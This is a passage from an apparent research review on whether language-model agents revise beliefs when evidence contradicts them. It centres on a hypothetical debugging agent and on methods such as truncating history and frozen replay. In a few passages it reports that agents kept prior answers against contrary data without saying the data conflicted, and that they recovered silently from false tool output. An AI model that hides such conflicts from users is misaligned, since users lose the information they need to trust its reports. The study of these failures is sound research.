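*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, attributes these results mainly to agents losing sight of the task and getting stuck in loops, rather than to failures of retrieval. The figures are more mixed. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 did not return to the right website in 72% of runs, nor did Llama 4 in 40%. In a further 21% to 43% of runs, depending on the model, the agent returned to the right site and still failed. Even some of those agents had forgotten details, including one that went back to a cruise company's site but searched without the port and destination that the task specified.

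Both studies show that long histories can make information harder to use, but neither required agents to give up a belief. The effect could be larger or smaller when the information contradicts what an agent already believes.

### Beliefs that drift

A long history can also change a model's beliefs before any contrary evidence arrives. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models from mid-2025 the same questions before and after various activities. Ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions changed 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions and 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers on political issues and 13.5% of GPT-5's.

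The researchers then masked the sentences most closely related to each question, up to 200 at a time. This did not consistently reduce the shift in the two models tested. A text's general outlook may influence a model as much as its specific arguments do, although even 200 sentences are a small part of a book.

This drift differs from the debugging agent's failure to use a contradiction. The agent keeps its belief after an observation has contradicted it, whereas the models changed their answers when no observation had settled the question. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because moral and political questions often have no agreed answer.

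Drift could still lead to the edit at turn 41. Thirty-five turns of reading about the configuration file might raise the agent's confidence that the file is to blame from 90% to 99%. If a tool that is right 95% of the time then reports otherwise, that confidence should fall only to 84%, so the agent would still suspect the file even if it weighed the report correctly. With a shorter history, the agent might have started at 90%, fallen to 32% after the report, and stopped suspecting the file, which would look like relief from crowding. To distinguish drift from crowding, an experimenter has to measure the agent's confidence just before the contrary report arrives, with both the long history and the short one.

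## Do models ignore contrary evidence even in short contexts?

In several studies, models given new evidence in exchanges of only a few turns often still answered wrongly. The long history may therefore not be the whole cause of the debugging agent's mistake at turn 41, and the agent might mishandle the test result even in a short input.

Some of these failures have causes other than a failure to revise. A short input is unlikely to crowd out evidence through length alone, but even a two-message conversation can contain a misleading remark or the model's own earlier answer. A wrong answer can also result from a logical error or from revising too much.

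### A test with an exact answer at every turn

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built BeliefTrack, a test in which a program computes exactly what a model should believe after each turn. In one of its two tasks, rule discovery, a hidden rule labels triples of numbers YES or NO. After every turn, the model must name all the rules from a list of candidates that fit the labels so far. Sometimes a message corrects an earlier label.

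Here is a simplified episode with four candidate rules: the numbers ascend, their sum is above 10, their sum is divisible by 3, or they form a mountain or valley (the middle number is the highest or lowest).

| Turn | Evidence | Rules that should remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 9, 4): YES | Sum above 10; divisible by 3; mountain or valley |
| 2 | (5, 9, 6): YES | Sum above 10; mountain or valley |
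| 3 | (0, 4, −9): NO | Sum above 10 |
| 4 | Correction: (0, 4, −9) is YES | Mountain or valley |

The numbers at turn 3 form a mountain, so the label NO rules out the "mountain or valley" rule. Their sum is −5, so NO fits the "sum above 10" rule. The correction reverses both conclusions, so the model has to drop the only rule it had kept and restore one it had rejected.

A *failed update* occurs when a correction changes the correct set of rules and the model does not give the new set. A *failed stay* occurs when new evidence leaves the correct set unchanged but the model gives a different one. For example, if turn 5 added (1, 8, 3): YES, "mountain or valley" should still be the only answer. In a *failed isolation*, the model answers an episode correctly but gets it wrong when an irrelevant comment is added to the same evidence, such as a confident claim that another rule is correct.

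The inputs really were short. The published episodes last four or five turns, usually with one or two triples in each, plus a list of ten rules. The other task, circuit diagnosis, has the same form, with possible faults in place of rules and instrument readings in place of triples. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026:

| Failure | Task | Unaided | With tracking instructions | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
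|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Rules | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Update | Rules | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Isolation | Rules | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
| Stay | Circuits | 43.2% | 47.4% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Update | Circuits | 62.7% | 63.5% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Isolation | Circuits | 95.4% | 81.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

The scoring is strict. The model attempts each episode three times, and the episode counts as failed if any attempt fails. The 60% for failed updates therefore means that 60 of 100 episodes failed at least once. The failure rate for individual attempts could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and would be about 26% if all the episodes were equally hard. The answer must also match the correct set exactly, so omitting one of three rules counts as a failure.

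A failed update doesn't show that the model kept its old answer, because any wrong set of rules counts as a failure. In one published example, the model misread the evidence and abandoned a correct rule. "Mountain or valley" was the only rule left, and the triple (9, −3, −6) was labeled NO. That label fits the rule, because the numbers only descend. The model reasoned that the triple fails the rule and that the rule was therefore wrong. It then noted that no candidates were left, wrote that "something's off", and submitted an empty list.

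The older Qwen2.5-7B failed in 97% to 99% of episodes of every type, whether or not the right set changed, so it is bad at the task in general. The rule-discovery prompt also forbids any text besides the answer, so this model could not check the rules one by one. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering, and its failure rate was 13 to 20 percentage points higher when the right set changed than when it stayed the same. This gap is better evidence of a specific difficulty with revision, although the two types of episode also differ in other ways.

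The tracking instructions, which told the model to discard corrected evidence and reconsider any candidates it had excluded because of that evidence, did not reduce Qwen3.5-9B's failed updates. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded answers more likely, worked much better. The reward was the number of rules in both the model's set and the right set, divided by the number in at least one of them. An answer of "mountain or valley" and "sum above 10" at turn 4 would earn one half.

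Training on the rule task cut failed updates on the circuit task by two thirds, so something the model learned carried over. It may have become more willing to revise, or just better at checking candidates against evidence. The inputs were no shorter than before, so their length had not made the task impossible.

Crowding may still play a small part. Failed updates became more common as more turns separated the wrong label from its correction, though those turns also added evidence to check. Larger models also made errors when Xu and colleagues added irrelevant, misleading comments to 135 rule-discovery episodes, with error rates ranging from 20.0% for GPT-5.2 to 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus. But such comments are a form of crowding by content, so these figures don't show how often the models would fail with the evidence alone.

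### Withdrawing a reason

A corrected label replaces a piece of evidence with its opposite, but often an agent learns only that a piece of evidence was worthless. Suppose the debugging agent was 50% sure that the configuration file was to blame, and an error message raised this to 90%. It then learns that the message came from a different server. Its confidence should return to 50%, whereas a contradiction from the 95% tool would have lowered it to 32%. If a second, independent message also points to the file, the agent may be right to keep its diagnosis.

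Unlike a contradiction, a withdrawal gives the agent no reason to think the claim is false, so the agent has to check what other support the claim has. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one case, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. A second message then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question, and the answer is still B because B has the highest score. In a matching case, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so the answer should change from B to A after the withdrawal.

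The whole conversation is two short messages and a one-letter reply. Before the withdrawal, the models were right almost every time. Afterwards, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of those where it should have stayed the same.

The models gave up conclusions that still had good support, which is the opposite of the mistake at turn 41. Their high score on the changing cases doesn't show that they reconsidered the evidence. In one published case, candidate S scored 837 and X scored 774. After S's priority was withdrawn, Gemma 3 12B and 27B both wrote that X had the highest score. They had apparently removed S from the comparison. If X had scored highest, the same mistake would have produced the right answer.

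Results also varied widely between models. Qwen3 32B kept the answer in 97.8% of the cases where it should have, Qwen3 14B in 17.1%, and OLMo 3 7B in 0.2%. When the models could write a brief reason before answering, the average across models rose to 74.5%. Qwen3 14B reached 97.5%, so most of its earlier failures came from having to answer immediately.

In a task about people moving between rooms, the models did slightly worse when withdrawing a report should change the answer (56.4% correct) than when it should not (64.5%). For example, if Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report should put her back in the kitchen. Part of the error is ordinary confusion, because the models answered only 76.1% of these questions correctly before any report was withdrawn. On two sets of logic problems, the models did better when the answer should change, but the new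 answer was always "Unknown", so a model that said "Unknown" after every withdrawal would have got all of those cases right.

Park and colleagues tested whether the model's earlier answer could have crowded out the evidence, even in such a short conversation. They blocked attention from the last position in the input, which the model uses to predict the first word of its reply. They blocked this position's attention to the original evidence, to the earlier answer, or to both, and averaged the effects over nine models.

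Blocking the earlier answer lowered accuracy on all four tasks even when the right answer changed, which is when an earlier answer should do the most harm. Accuracy fell by 16.4 points on the room task and by 1.1 to 1.4 points on the other three. In the priority cases where the answer should stay the same, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, so the models made some use of the scores.

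These results don't suggest that the earlier answer caused the errors, but they can't rule it out. Information from that answer could already have reached later parts of the input, such as the repeated question, which the model could still attend to. The blocking also stopped after the first word of the reply. The unblocked results came from separately generated conversations on different software, so differences of a point or two mean little. In a second version, which used matched conversations and blocked up to four positions at a time, blocking the earlier answer improved accuracy on changing cases by at most 0.9 points.

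Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Further training on the priority task raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy in such cases from 17.1% to 99.8%. However, the same training improved the five models tested by only 2 to 6 points on average in the other three tasks. The models had mostly learned the priority task, and their gains carried over less than in BeliefTrack.

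### Clarifying a request

Users more often clarify a request than withdraw a premise. Suppose someone asks for help with a memo for a "review", and the model assumes they mean a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed software launch. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to patch their first draft when they should start again, so traces of the original misunderstanding remain.

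In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash attempted 290 writing, planning and coding tasks, presented as short dialogues that explicitly clarified an ambiguous request. When the ambiguous request came first, Pro succeeded in 42.8% of trials and Flash in 45.7%. When the clarified version came first, Pro succeeded in 50.0% and Flash in 55.4%. Both orders contained equivalent information, so the order affected success even in a short input.

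Lingering beliefs probably explain only part of the failures. A judging model scored each answer for traces of the old interpretation. With an ordinary conversation history, the average score was 0.177, and 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more. If the scores were whole numbers, fewer than 18% of answers contained any trace, but about 57% failed the task. The judge also rated the models as changing their behaviour after the clarification in 90.7% of trials.

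Coding provides the strongest support for the theory. Models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of coding trials but revised their work in only 86.4%, and their code had about twice as many traces of the old reading as their prose. This makes sense, since an early choice of data format can shape a whole program. When the researchers told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild in a small additional test, the traces disappeared and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, but most trials still failed for some other reason.

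The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models tested. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a more general sensitivity to the order of information.

### Data that contradict the textbook

The models in these studies read their evidence in messages, but *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents that had to find evidence by analysing data files. The agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, which measures the activity of genes in individual cells. One question asks which gene scientists used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a standard marker for these cells.

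Each question came with its original data and three edited versions. In the *harmless* version, the researchers shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the donors. In the *withdrawn* version, they removed the evidence for the answer, in this case by deleting PECAM1 from the files. In the *reversed* version, they made the data support a different option, here by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker for muscle stem cells. They confirmed every edit with a statistic chosen in advance.

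The harmless version shows how often answers change for reasons unrelated to the evidence, which could include variation between runs or some incidental effect of rewriting the files. On these questions, the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, both after a harmless edit and when rerun with no edit. Changes in answers after a reversal are therefore almost entirely a response to the evidence.

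On four harder genetics problems, the agents' estimates moved as the reversed data required in only 53% of cases. But in the baseline, repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so the 53% figure doesn't by itself show that the agents used evidence poorly.

Each run was a fresh session, and the median run took five or six turns, so no long history could have interfered. Even so, the agents often kept the original answer when the data pointed elsewhere:

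| Model | Correct with no data | Correct with original data | Followed reversed data | Kept original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85% | 98% | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 100% | 52% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 87% | 72% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 100% | 65% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 94% | 63% | 31% |

The agents knew most of the answers before opening a file. To test whether this knowledge interfered with their use of the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. The share of runs in which agents followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they gave more weight to what they already knew when the real names were visible.

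Setting aside contrary evidence can be reasonable. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, and 1 in 100 datasets has its labels mixed up. After seeing data that contradict its belief, it should still be about 91% sure. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 found that the gene for the light-sensitive pigment of rod cells was far more active in cone cells. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. It was right to suspect the column, which the researchers had altered. The PECAM1 question is also about what scientists used, which doesn't change when two columns are swapped.

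The agents were more responsive to reversed data when the reversal was plausible. In three questions, the reversal changed how the mix of cell types differed between groups of patients, which doesn't contradict textbook knowledge. The Claude agents never kept the original answer to these questions. On two of the three, they followed the reversed data in every run, although they had answered both correctly without any data. The third question allows a second defensible analysis.

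Good judgement can't explain every run that kept the original answer, though, because most of them didn't mention any conflict with the data. An agent with good reason to distrust its data should say so, since a user may need to know that the file is faulty.

The results for withdrawn evidence depend partly on the format of the questions. In 35% of the runs with withdrawn evidence, the Claude agents said that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. They had to choose one of the options, however, and could often reach the original answer by eliminating the others. When the researchers added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data.

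### Recovering from a false tool result

Other agents usually reach the right answer despite false evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article, replaced one important tool output with a corrupted one, and let the agent continue with working tools. The study included 3,175 such runs with three models, and 87.5% of the judged runs still ended in the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

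In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent recovered and got the answer right without ever saying that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually did not notice when it was false and fluently written.

An agent that recovers silently may have revised a false belief without mentioning it. It may also have never believed the false output, already known the answer, or found it later by another route. The 87.5% therefore measures how often agents recover, and the share that changed a belief may be lower. Prior knowledge also helps agents here, because the right answer is true in the real world. In the single-cell study, relying on prior knowledge counted against them.

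Some agents accept false evidence over a correct belief. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before a tool gave it wrong information, and in 43 of them (13.9%) it switched to a wrong answer. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that tool evidence can help when a model's belief is weak but can also overwrite strong, correct beliefs.

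### How general is the failure?

Models can fail to revise correctly even in a short context, so the mistake at turn 41 could happen without a long history. But the evidence doesn't show that language models generally ignore contradictions. In the retraction study, models usually erred by changing an answer that should have stayed the same. Many of the worst results come from small models, some of which had to answer without reasoning, and both reasoning and training greatly reduced the errors.

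The clearest cases where recent agents kept an answer despite contrary evidence are those where the evidence conflicted with well-established knowledge. The debugging agent had noticed one odd setting in the configuration file but had no such knowledge about the file. In that respect it resembles the agents that saw coded gene names, which followed the reversed data 93% of the time.

The comparison is imperfect because those agents saw the reversed data from the start of a fresh run and had no earlier conclusion to abandon. BeliefTrack, the retraction study and the clarification study test conclusions that a model formed earlier in the conversation, but mostly with smaller or older models and without real tools. None of these experiments tests a recent agent in a short run where it forms a diagnosis and then gets a reliable test result that contradicts it.

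Error rates also varied too much between models and tasks to generalize. Of two models in the same family, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, one kept 17.1% of the answers it should have kept and the other kept 97.8%. An experimenter has to give the debugging agent the same decision with less history to find out whether it would have dropped the file in a short input.

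## What does cutting the history to the last few turns test?

Truncation returns the debugging agent to turn 41 with less history. If it now leaves the configuration file alone, the missing turns may have been keeping it from using the test result. If it edits the file again, the cause may lie in the turns that remain, or in a failure to revise. The test runs as follows:

1. Choose a decision that comes after the contrary evidence, such as turn 41.
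2. Decide in advance which responses the evidence supports. Here that could be any next step that stops treating the file as the cause, such as inspecting a file that is on the list.
3. Build a short history from the instructions, the task and the last *k* turns, including the turn that holds the evidence.
4. Ask the model for its next step many times with the short history and many times with the full one.
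5. Compare how often it gives a supported response.

Cutting the history to the last few turns is a type of frozen replay, in which the experimenter stops a recorded run at one point, edits its history and has the model generate the next step again.

The experimenter also has to rerun the model with the full history, because its answers vary and some mistakes disappear on a second try. Li, Fu and colleagues (2027), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model redo everything that followed. Scores averaged 14.8 points out of 100 higher than in the original conversations. But the researchers had picked those conversations because they went badly, so a second attempt would probably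 have improved some of them anyway. For 40 conversations with one model, they also redid the same stretches without the edit, and the edited versions scored 8.5 points higher than these unedited reruns. Even with random variation in the model's word choice turned off, 17 of 60 edits, each tried three times, did not have the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) every time.

The result also depends on which decision the experimenter picks. *When to Forget* (2026) measured how much a record of six failed checks for an open slot helped an agent at two points in the same course-selection run. The record was identical at both points, but how much it helped the rest of the run differed. A cut at turn 41 therefore tests only the decision at that turn, and a general claim needs decisions from many runs. If the experimenter picks only decisions that the agent got wrong, the results can't show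 how often a long history leads to a mistake.

### How many turns to keep

The kept turns must include the evidence. The test result arrived at turn 40, so even *k* = 1 includes it, but a result from turn 15 would need a *k* of at least 26. With a smaller *k*, the agent would have to decide without the evidence, and a wrong answer would not measure its willingness to revise. *LUMINA* (2026), a study of multi-turn agents, removed the earlier steps only when it also supplied a summary of the current state.

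The test needs several values of *k*. If supported answers become steadily rarer as *k* grows, the amount of history may be the cause. A sudden drop between *k* = 36 and *k* = 37 would point to turn 4, where the agent first blamed the file, because that turn enters the input only at *k* = 37. But each extra turn adds both length and content, so separating their effects requires comparing histories of equal length.

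A small *k* can still leave a lot of text. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) cut long agent runs to the task and the two most recent exchanges, which still left 26% of the original tokens. If one of the last three turns holds a huge log, the short history may be nearly as crowded as the full one. Experimenters should therefore report the number of tokens as well as turns.

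### With and without the evidence

If the agent abandons the file more often after the cut, it may be responding to the test result. But the cut also removes more than thirty turns of work on the file, so the agent might move on even without a test result because it can no longer see why it suspected the file. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to run both the full and shortened histories with and without the test result.

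The cleanest way to remove the evidence is to keep the turn and change only the result. For turn 40, the experimenter could replace the list with one that breaks off before it reaches any configuration files. Deleting the turn would also remove the agent's decision to run the test, which may itself be a sign of doubt. *Reframe* (2026) describes a test of this kind for models that answer questions about images. The request to crop the picture and the accompanying text stay the same, and only the returned image changes.

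The condition without evidence matters because agents sometimes act without evidence. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In controlled versions of the tasks, agents sometimes looked up relevant information and then acted even though the decisive evidence was missing. When that evidence was present, such an agent would sometimes act correctly without relying on it.

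Responsiveness, or R, measures the difference the evidence makes:

R = rate of supported answers with the evidence − rate of supported answers without it

The experimenter calculates R for the full history, for the short history and for a reference. The reference is a fresh prompt that holds only the claim, the evidence and the question. It might state that somebody suspects the configuration file, give the list of loaded files, and ask whether the file could be causing the fault. Two estimates follow:

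crowding estimate = R(short) − R(full)

remaining deficit = R(reference) − R(short)

Wang and colleagues used part of this design in their household-task study of belief inertia. They measured the agents' beliefs before and after the contrary result arrived, which gives something like R(full), but they had no short-history condition to compare it with.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, came closer. Models answered the same questions with no evidence, with the evidence alone, and with the evidence inside a long input. Xia then calculated how much of the benefit of the evidence survived in the long input:

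share recovered = (score with long input − score with no evidence) ÷ (score with evidence alone − score with no evidence)

On synthetic questions, three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters recovered between 79% and nearly all of the benefit with 4,000-token inputs, but about 15% with 32,000-token inputs. Crowding can evidently be severe in small models, but these models had no earlier belief to give up. Xia's no-evidence condition also contained only the question. An agent's history can itself shift the answer in either direction, so each history needs its own no-evidence condition.

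### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs all six conditions on a set of decisions like turn 41 and gets these invented results:

| What the model sees | Supported answers with evidence | Supported answers without evidence | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Last three turns | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Fresh prompt | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

R is 60 points lower with the full history than with the fresh prompt. Removing the old turns recovers 10 of those points (35 − 25), and 50 remain (85 − 35).

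An experimenter who ran only the two histories with evidence would see supported answers rise from 30% to 45%, and could wrongly attribute all 15 points to better use of the evidence. 5 of those points appear even without evidence. If the agent had given the supported answer 20% of the time with the last three turns and no evidence, R would be 25 points for both histories, and none of the rise would be due to the test result.

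The same comparison also doesn't show how much improvement is still possible. Supported answers increase by half, from 30% to 45%, which looks like a successful repair unless it is compared with the 95% the model reaches with the fresh prompt.

The 10 recovered points are less secure than the 50 that remain, because they depend on how one measures a difference. If an agent gives the supported answer 60% of the time without the evidence, R can be at most 40 points. *Reframe* accounts for this by measuring the share of errors made without the evidence that disappear when it is present. In the example, that share is 26% with the full history (25 of 95), 39% with the last three turns (35 of 90) and 94% in the fresh prompt (85 of 90), so cutting the history still appears to help.

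On the odds scale that Bayes' rule uses, cutting the history to the last three turns did not increase the effect of the evidence. The evidence multiplied the odds of a supported answer by about 8.1 with the full history, 7.4 with the last three turns and 171 in the fresh prompt. With fewer turns in the history, the agent's belief may simply have drifted less before the result arrived, which should appear in the conditions without evidence.

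Odds aren't necessarily the right scale, since how often an agent gives an answer is not the same as how confident it is. But a gain that appears on one reasonable scale and vanishes on another is weak evidence of crowding. The gap between the last three turns and the fresh prompt is large on all three scales. Experimenters should publish all six rates so that readers can check this.

### Reading the result

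Other patterns would support different interpretations. The values below are R in percentage points. Each interpretation assumes enough trials to show that the differences are not due to chance.

| R(full) | R(short) | R(reference) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 85 | The agent uses the evidence well, and there is little to explain. |
| 25 | 80 | 85 | The removed turns account for most of the lost responsiveness. |
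| 25 | 35 | 85 | The removed turns account for a small part at most. The rest could come from the kept turns or from a failure to revise. |
| 25 | 25 | 85 | The cut brought no net gain. The kept turns or a failure to revise could be responsible. |
| 25 | 25 | 30 | The model makes little use of this evidence even on its own. It may misread or distrust it, or may already give the supported answer without it. |
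| 60 | 20 | 85 | The cut probably removed something the agent needed. |
| 25 | 85 | 60 | The fresh prompt leaves out something useful, so it is a poor reference. |

The crowding estimate is the net effect of cutting the old turns. If those turns contained both distracting remarks about the file and a log that helped the agent interpret the test, losing the log could hurt the agent as much as losing the remarks helped it. R would then be the same with both histories, even though crowding was real. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a software agent needs its early observations again once a later test contradicts its diagnosis.

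The fresh prompt is also not a guaranteed upper limit. Xia divided 200 HotpotQA questions into 38 groups. In 9 or 10 of them, depending on the model, the evidence alone produced no better score than no evidence. Sometimes the model could already answer well without it, and sometimes the isolated passages may have left out useful surrounding text. An experimenter should check that R(reference) is high before treating the distance from it as a deficit. If it is low, the experimenter should fix the evidence or the question before working on the history.

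### What the kept turns still contain

Some of the 50 remaining points could come from crowding by the content of the last three turns, which the cut left in place, rather than from a failure to use evidence. For example, the agent may have written at turn 38 that the configuration still looks wrong, and at turn 39 that it will try another timeout value next. Both remarks sit right beside the test result.

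The fresh prompt also differs from the short history in several ways. It attributes the claim to someone else and contains no plan, logs or tools. It also asks a direct question, whereas the agent at turn 41 only had to choose its next step. Any of these differences could raise R.

Whether a model corrects a wrong claim can depend heavily on where the claim appears to come from. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models explicitly corrected these claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the same claims appeared as their own.

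An experimenter can divide the 50 points further by adding conditions between the fresh prompt and the last three turns. For example, if R falls from 85 to 60 when the fresh prompt presents the claim as the model's own earlier statement, authorship accounts for 25 of the 50 points. The plan, the logs and the form of the question account for the other 25. The split could differ if the experimenter made the changes in another order.

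Whether the authorship effect counts as crowding depends partly on how crowding is defined. The agent's statement that the file is to blame is text in the input, but it also expresses the belief the agent should revise. Removing the statement shows how the model would judge somebody else's diagnosis, not whether it can give up its own.

### One decision or a whole run

Frozen replay isolates a single decision, because both versions of the agent face the same situation after the same events and only the text in front of them differs. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding which agent in a group caused a failure, includes a similar replay that could rerun just the agents' final vote from an archived session while varying what each agent had read beforehand. Agents that had seen one another's assessments tended to agree on a culprit, often the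 wrong one.

When there is no short list of possible answers, experimenters can compare whole sets of next steps. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, sampled 16 next actions from the model Kimi-K3 with its original history and 16 with its earlier reasoning deleted. They scored the distance between two actions by how few tokens the actions had in common, and then calculated:

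shift = 2 × average distance between the two sets − average distance within one set − average distance within the other

To judge whether a shift could be due to chance, the researchers compared it with the shifts they got by randomly splitting the 32 actions into two groups 2,000 times. Deleting all the earlier reasoning changed the next action significantly at 25.0% of the turns tested in software repair tasks and 37.9% in general tool-use tasks. Deleting only the passages that another model had marked as waste did so at 3.0% and 10.5%. About 5% of turns would pass this test by chance, so the 3.0% alone is not evidence of an effect, although pooling the software turns did reveal a very small one. The method detects that an action changed but not whether it got better or worse, so a test of belief revision must also specify which actions the evidence supports.

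Asking the agent for a single next step requires only the text of the history. Letting it continue also requires restoring its files, its programs and the state of any random processes in its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration with a fixed script in place of a model, in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each of 24 saved states five times. The five copies of a state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They diverged because the saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When that position was saved too, every copy matched the original.

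Comparing the copies with each other would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend continuing a restored run with its history unedited and checking it against the original. The task's final score was the same in every case, though, so it's unclear how much such differences matter for an agent's behaviour. Few studies restore a working state partway through a run and continue the same agent. Two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures, and one counted a single paper that did this, while the other counted three.

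Even a perfectly restored environment won't match the shortened history. By turn 41 the agent has been changing settings in the configuration file for thirty-five turns. An agent that sees only the last three turns will find unfamiliar values in the file and may suspect the file for that reason. Frozen replay measures the effect of what the agent reads, with the results of its earlier actions held fixed. To include the effect of those actions, the experimenter has to start the two versions earlier and let them diverge.

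In a closed-loop run, the harness starts a fresh run and applies the same rule, such as keeping only the last three turns, at every step. The agent may then read different logs, form a different diagnosis and never run the test that it ran at turn 40. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) calls this "trajectory amplification", where a small change to the history affects which tool the agent picks, and therefore what it sees next and when it stops. On 80 tasks in the paper, deleting all the agent's earlier reasoning raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.718. This gain could come from using the same evidence better or from finding better evidence.

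Short histories have helped agents in some closed-loop runs and hurt them in others. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports that an agent filling in expense forms did better with only its last five tool calls than with its full history. The paper's explanation is that early results described outdated versions of the form.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it saw a shorter window of recent turns. This task suits truncation unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Each total the model wrote also became part of its later input, so a shorter window exposed it to fewer of its own mistakes.

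In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents worked in simulated phone and web apps while the harness repeatedly replaced their older history. They completed fewer tasks as the space for history shrank, even though they could look up the lost information again. None of these three results shows whether an agent with a short history would be more likely to give up a belief that the evidence contradicts.

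In an intermediate design, researchers make one cut in a recorded run and then let the agent continue. Zeng and colleagues also tried this on the tool-use tasks. Deleting the supposed waste after the first turn lowered the share of tasks solved from 75.3% to 65.6%, but similar deletions after the second or third turn made almost no difference. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) used continuations to trace the harm in closed-loop runs to individual points where the harness had compressed the history. Most compressions did mild harm, and a few caused the severe damage. The agents often took extra steps afterwards, apparently to reconstruct what they had lost.

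## What else is lost when the history is cut?

By turn 41, the debugging agent's history contains more than its theory about the configuration file. It may have found at turn 12 that another program was using the service's port, and at turn 20 that a longer timeout made no difference. Keeping only the last three turns removes these findings along with the distracting remarks. The agent might then try a longer timeout again, or open the configuration file only to check which values it had changed. An observer could mistake either step for a return to the old diagnosis.

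Such losses can cancel out the benefit of reducing crowding. *Learning What Not to Forget* (Lia and Mazumder, 2026) reports a possible case. The study tested an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, on 168 tasks in simulated apps. One version kept its full history, another kept only recent steps, and a third kept the last five steps plus up to 2,048 tokens of older steps that a small statistical model picked as likely to matter later.

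| History kept | Easy tasks (57) | Medium tasks (48) | Hard tasks (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 57.9% | 43.8% | 31.7% |
| Recent steps | 59.6% | 27.1% | 17.5% |
| Recent steps and selected older ones | 73.7% | 37.5% | 14.3% |

On the easy tasks, the agent did about as well with only the recent steps as with the full history, but much better with the recent steps plus selected older ones. Crowding may therefore have hurt the agent when it had the full history, even though cutting to recent steps made almost no difference, because that cut also removed useful details. However, the gap between 57.9% and 73.7% is only nine tasks, and on the hard tasks both cuts hurt performance.

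One task was to build a playlist from songs listed in a note. The agent that could see only its recent steps lost both the note and its login details, so it kept logging in and fetching the note until it ran out of steps. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a command line, reports that agents also repeated finished work when a fault left them with a short fragment of their history. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

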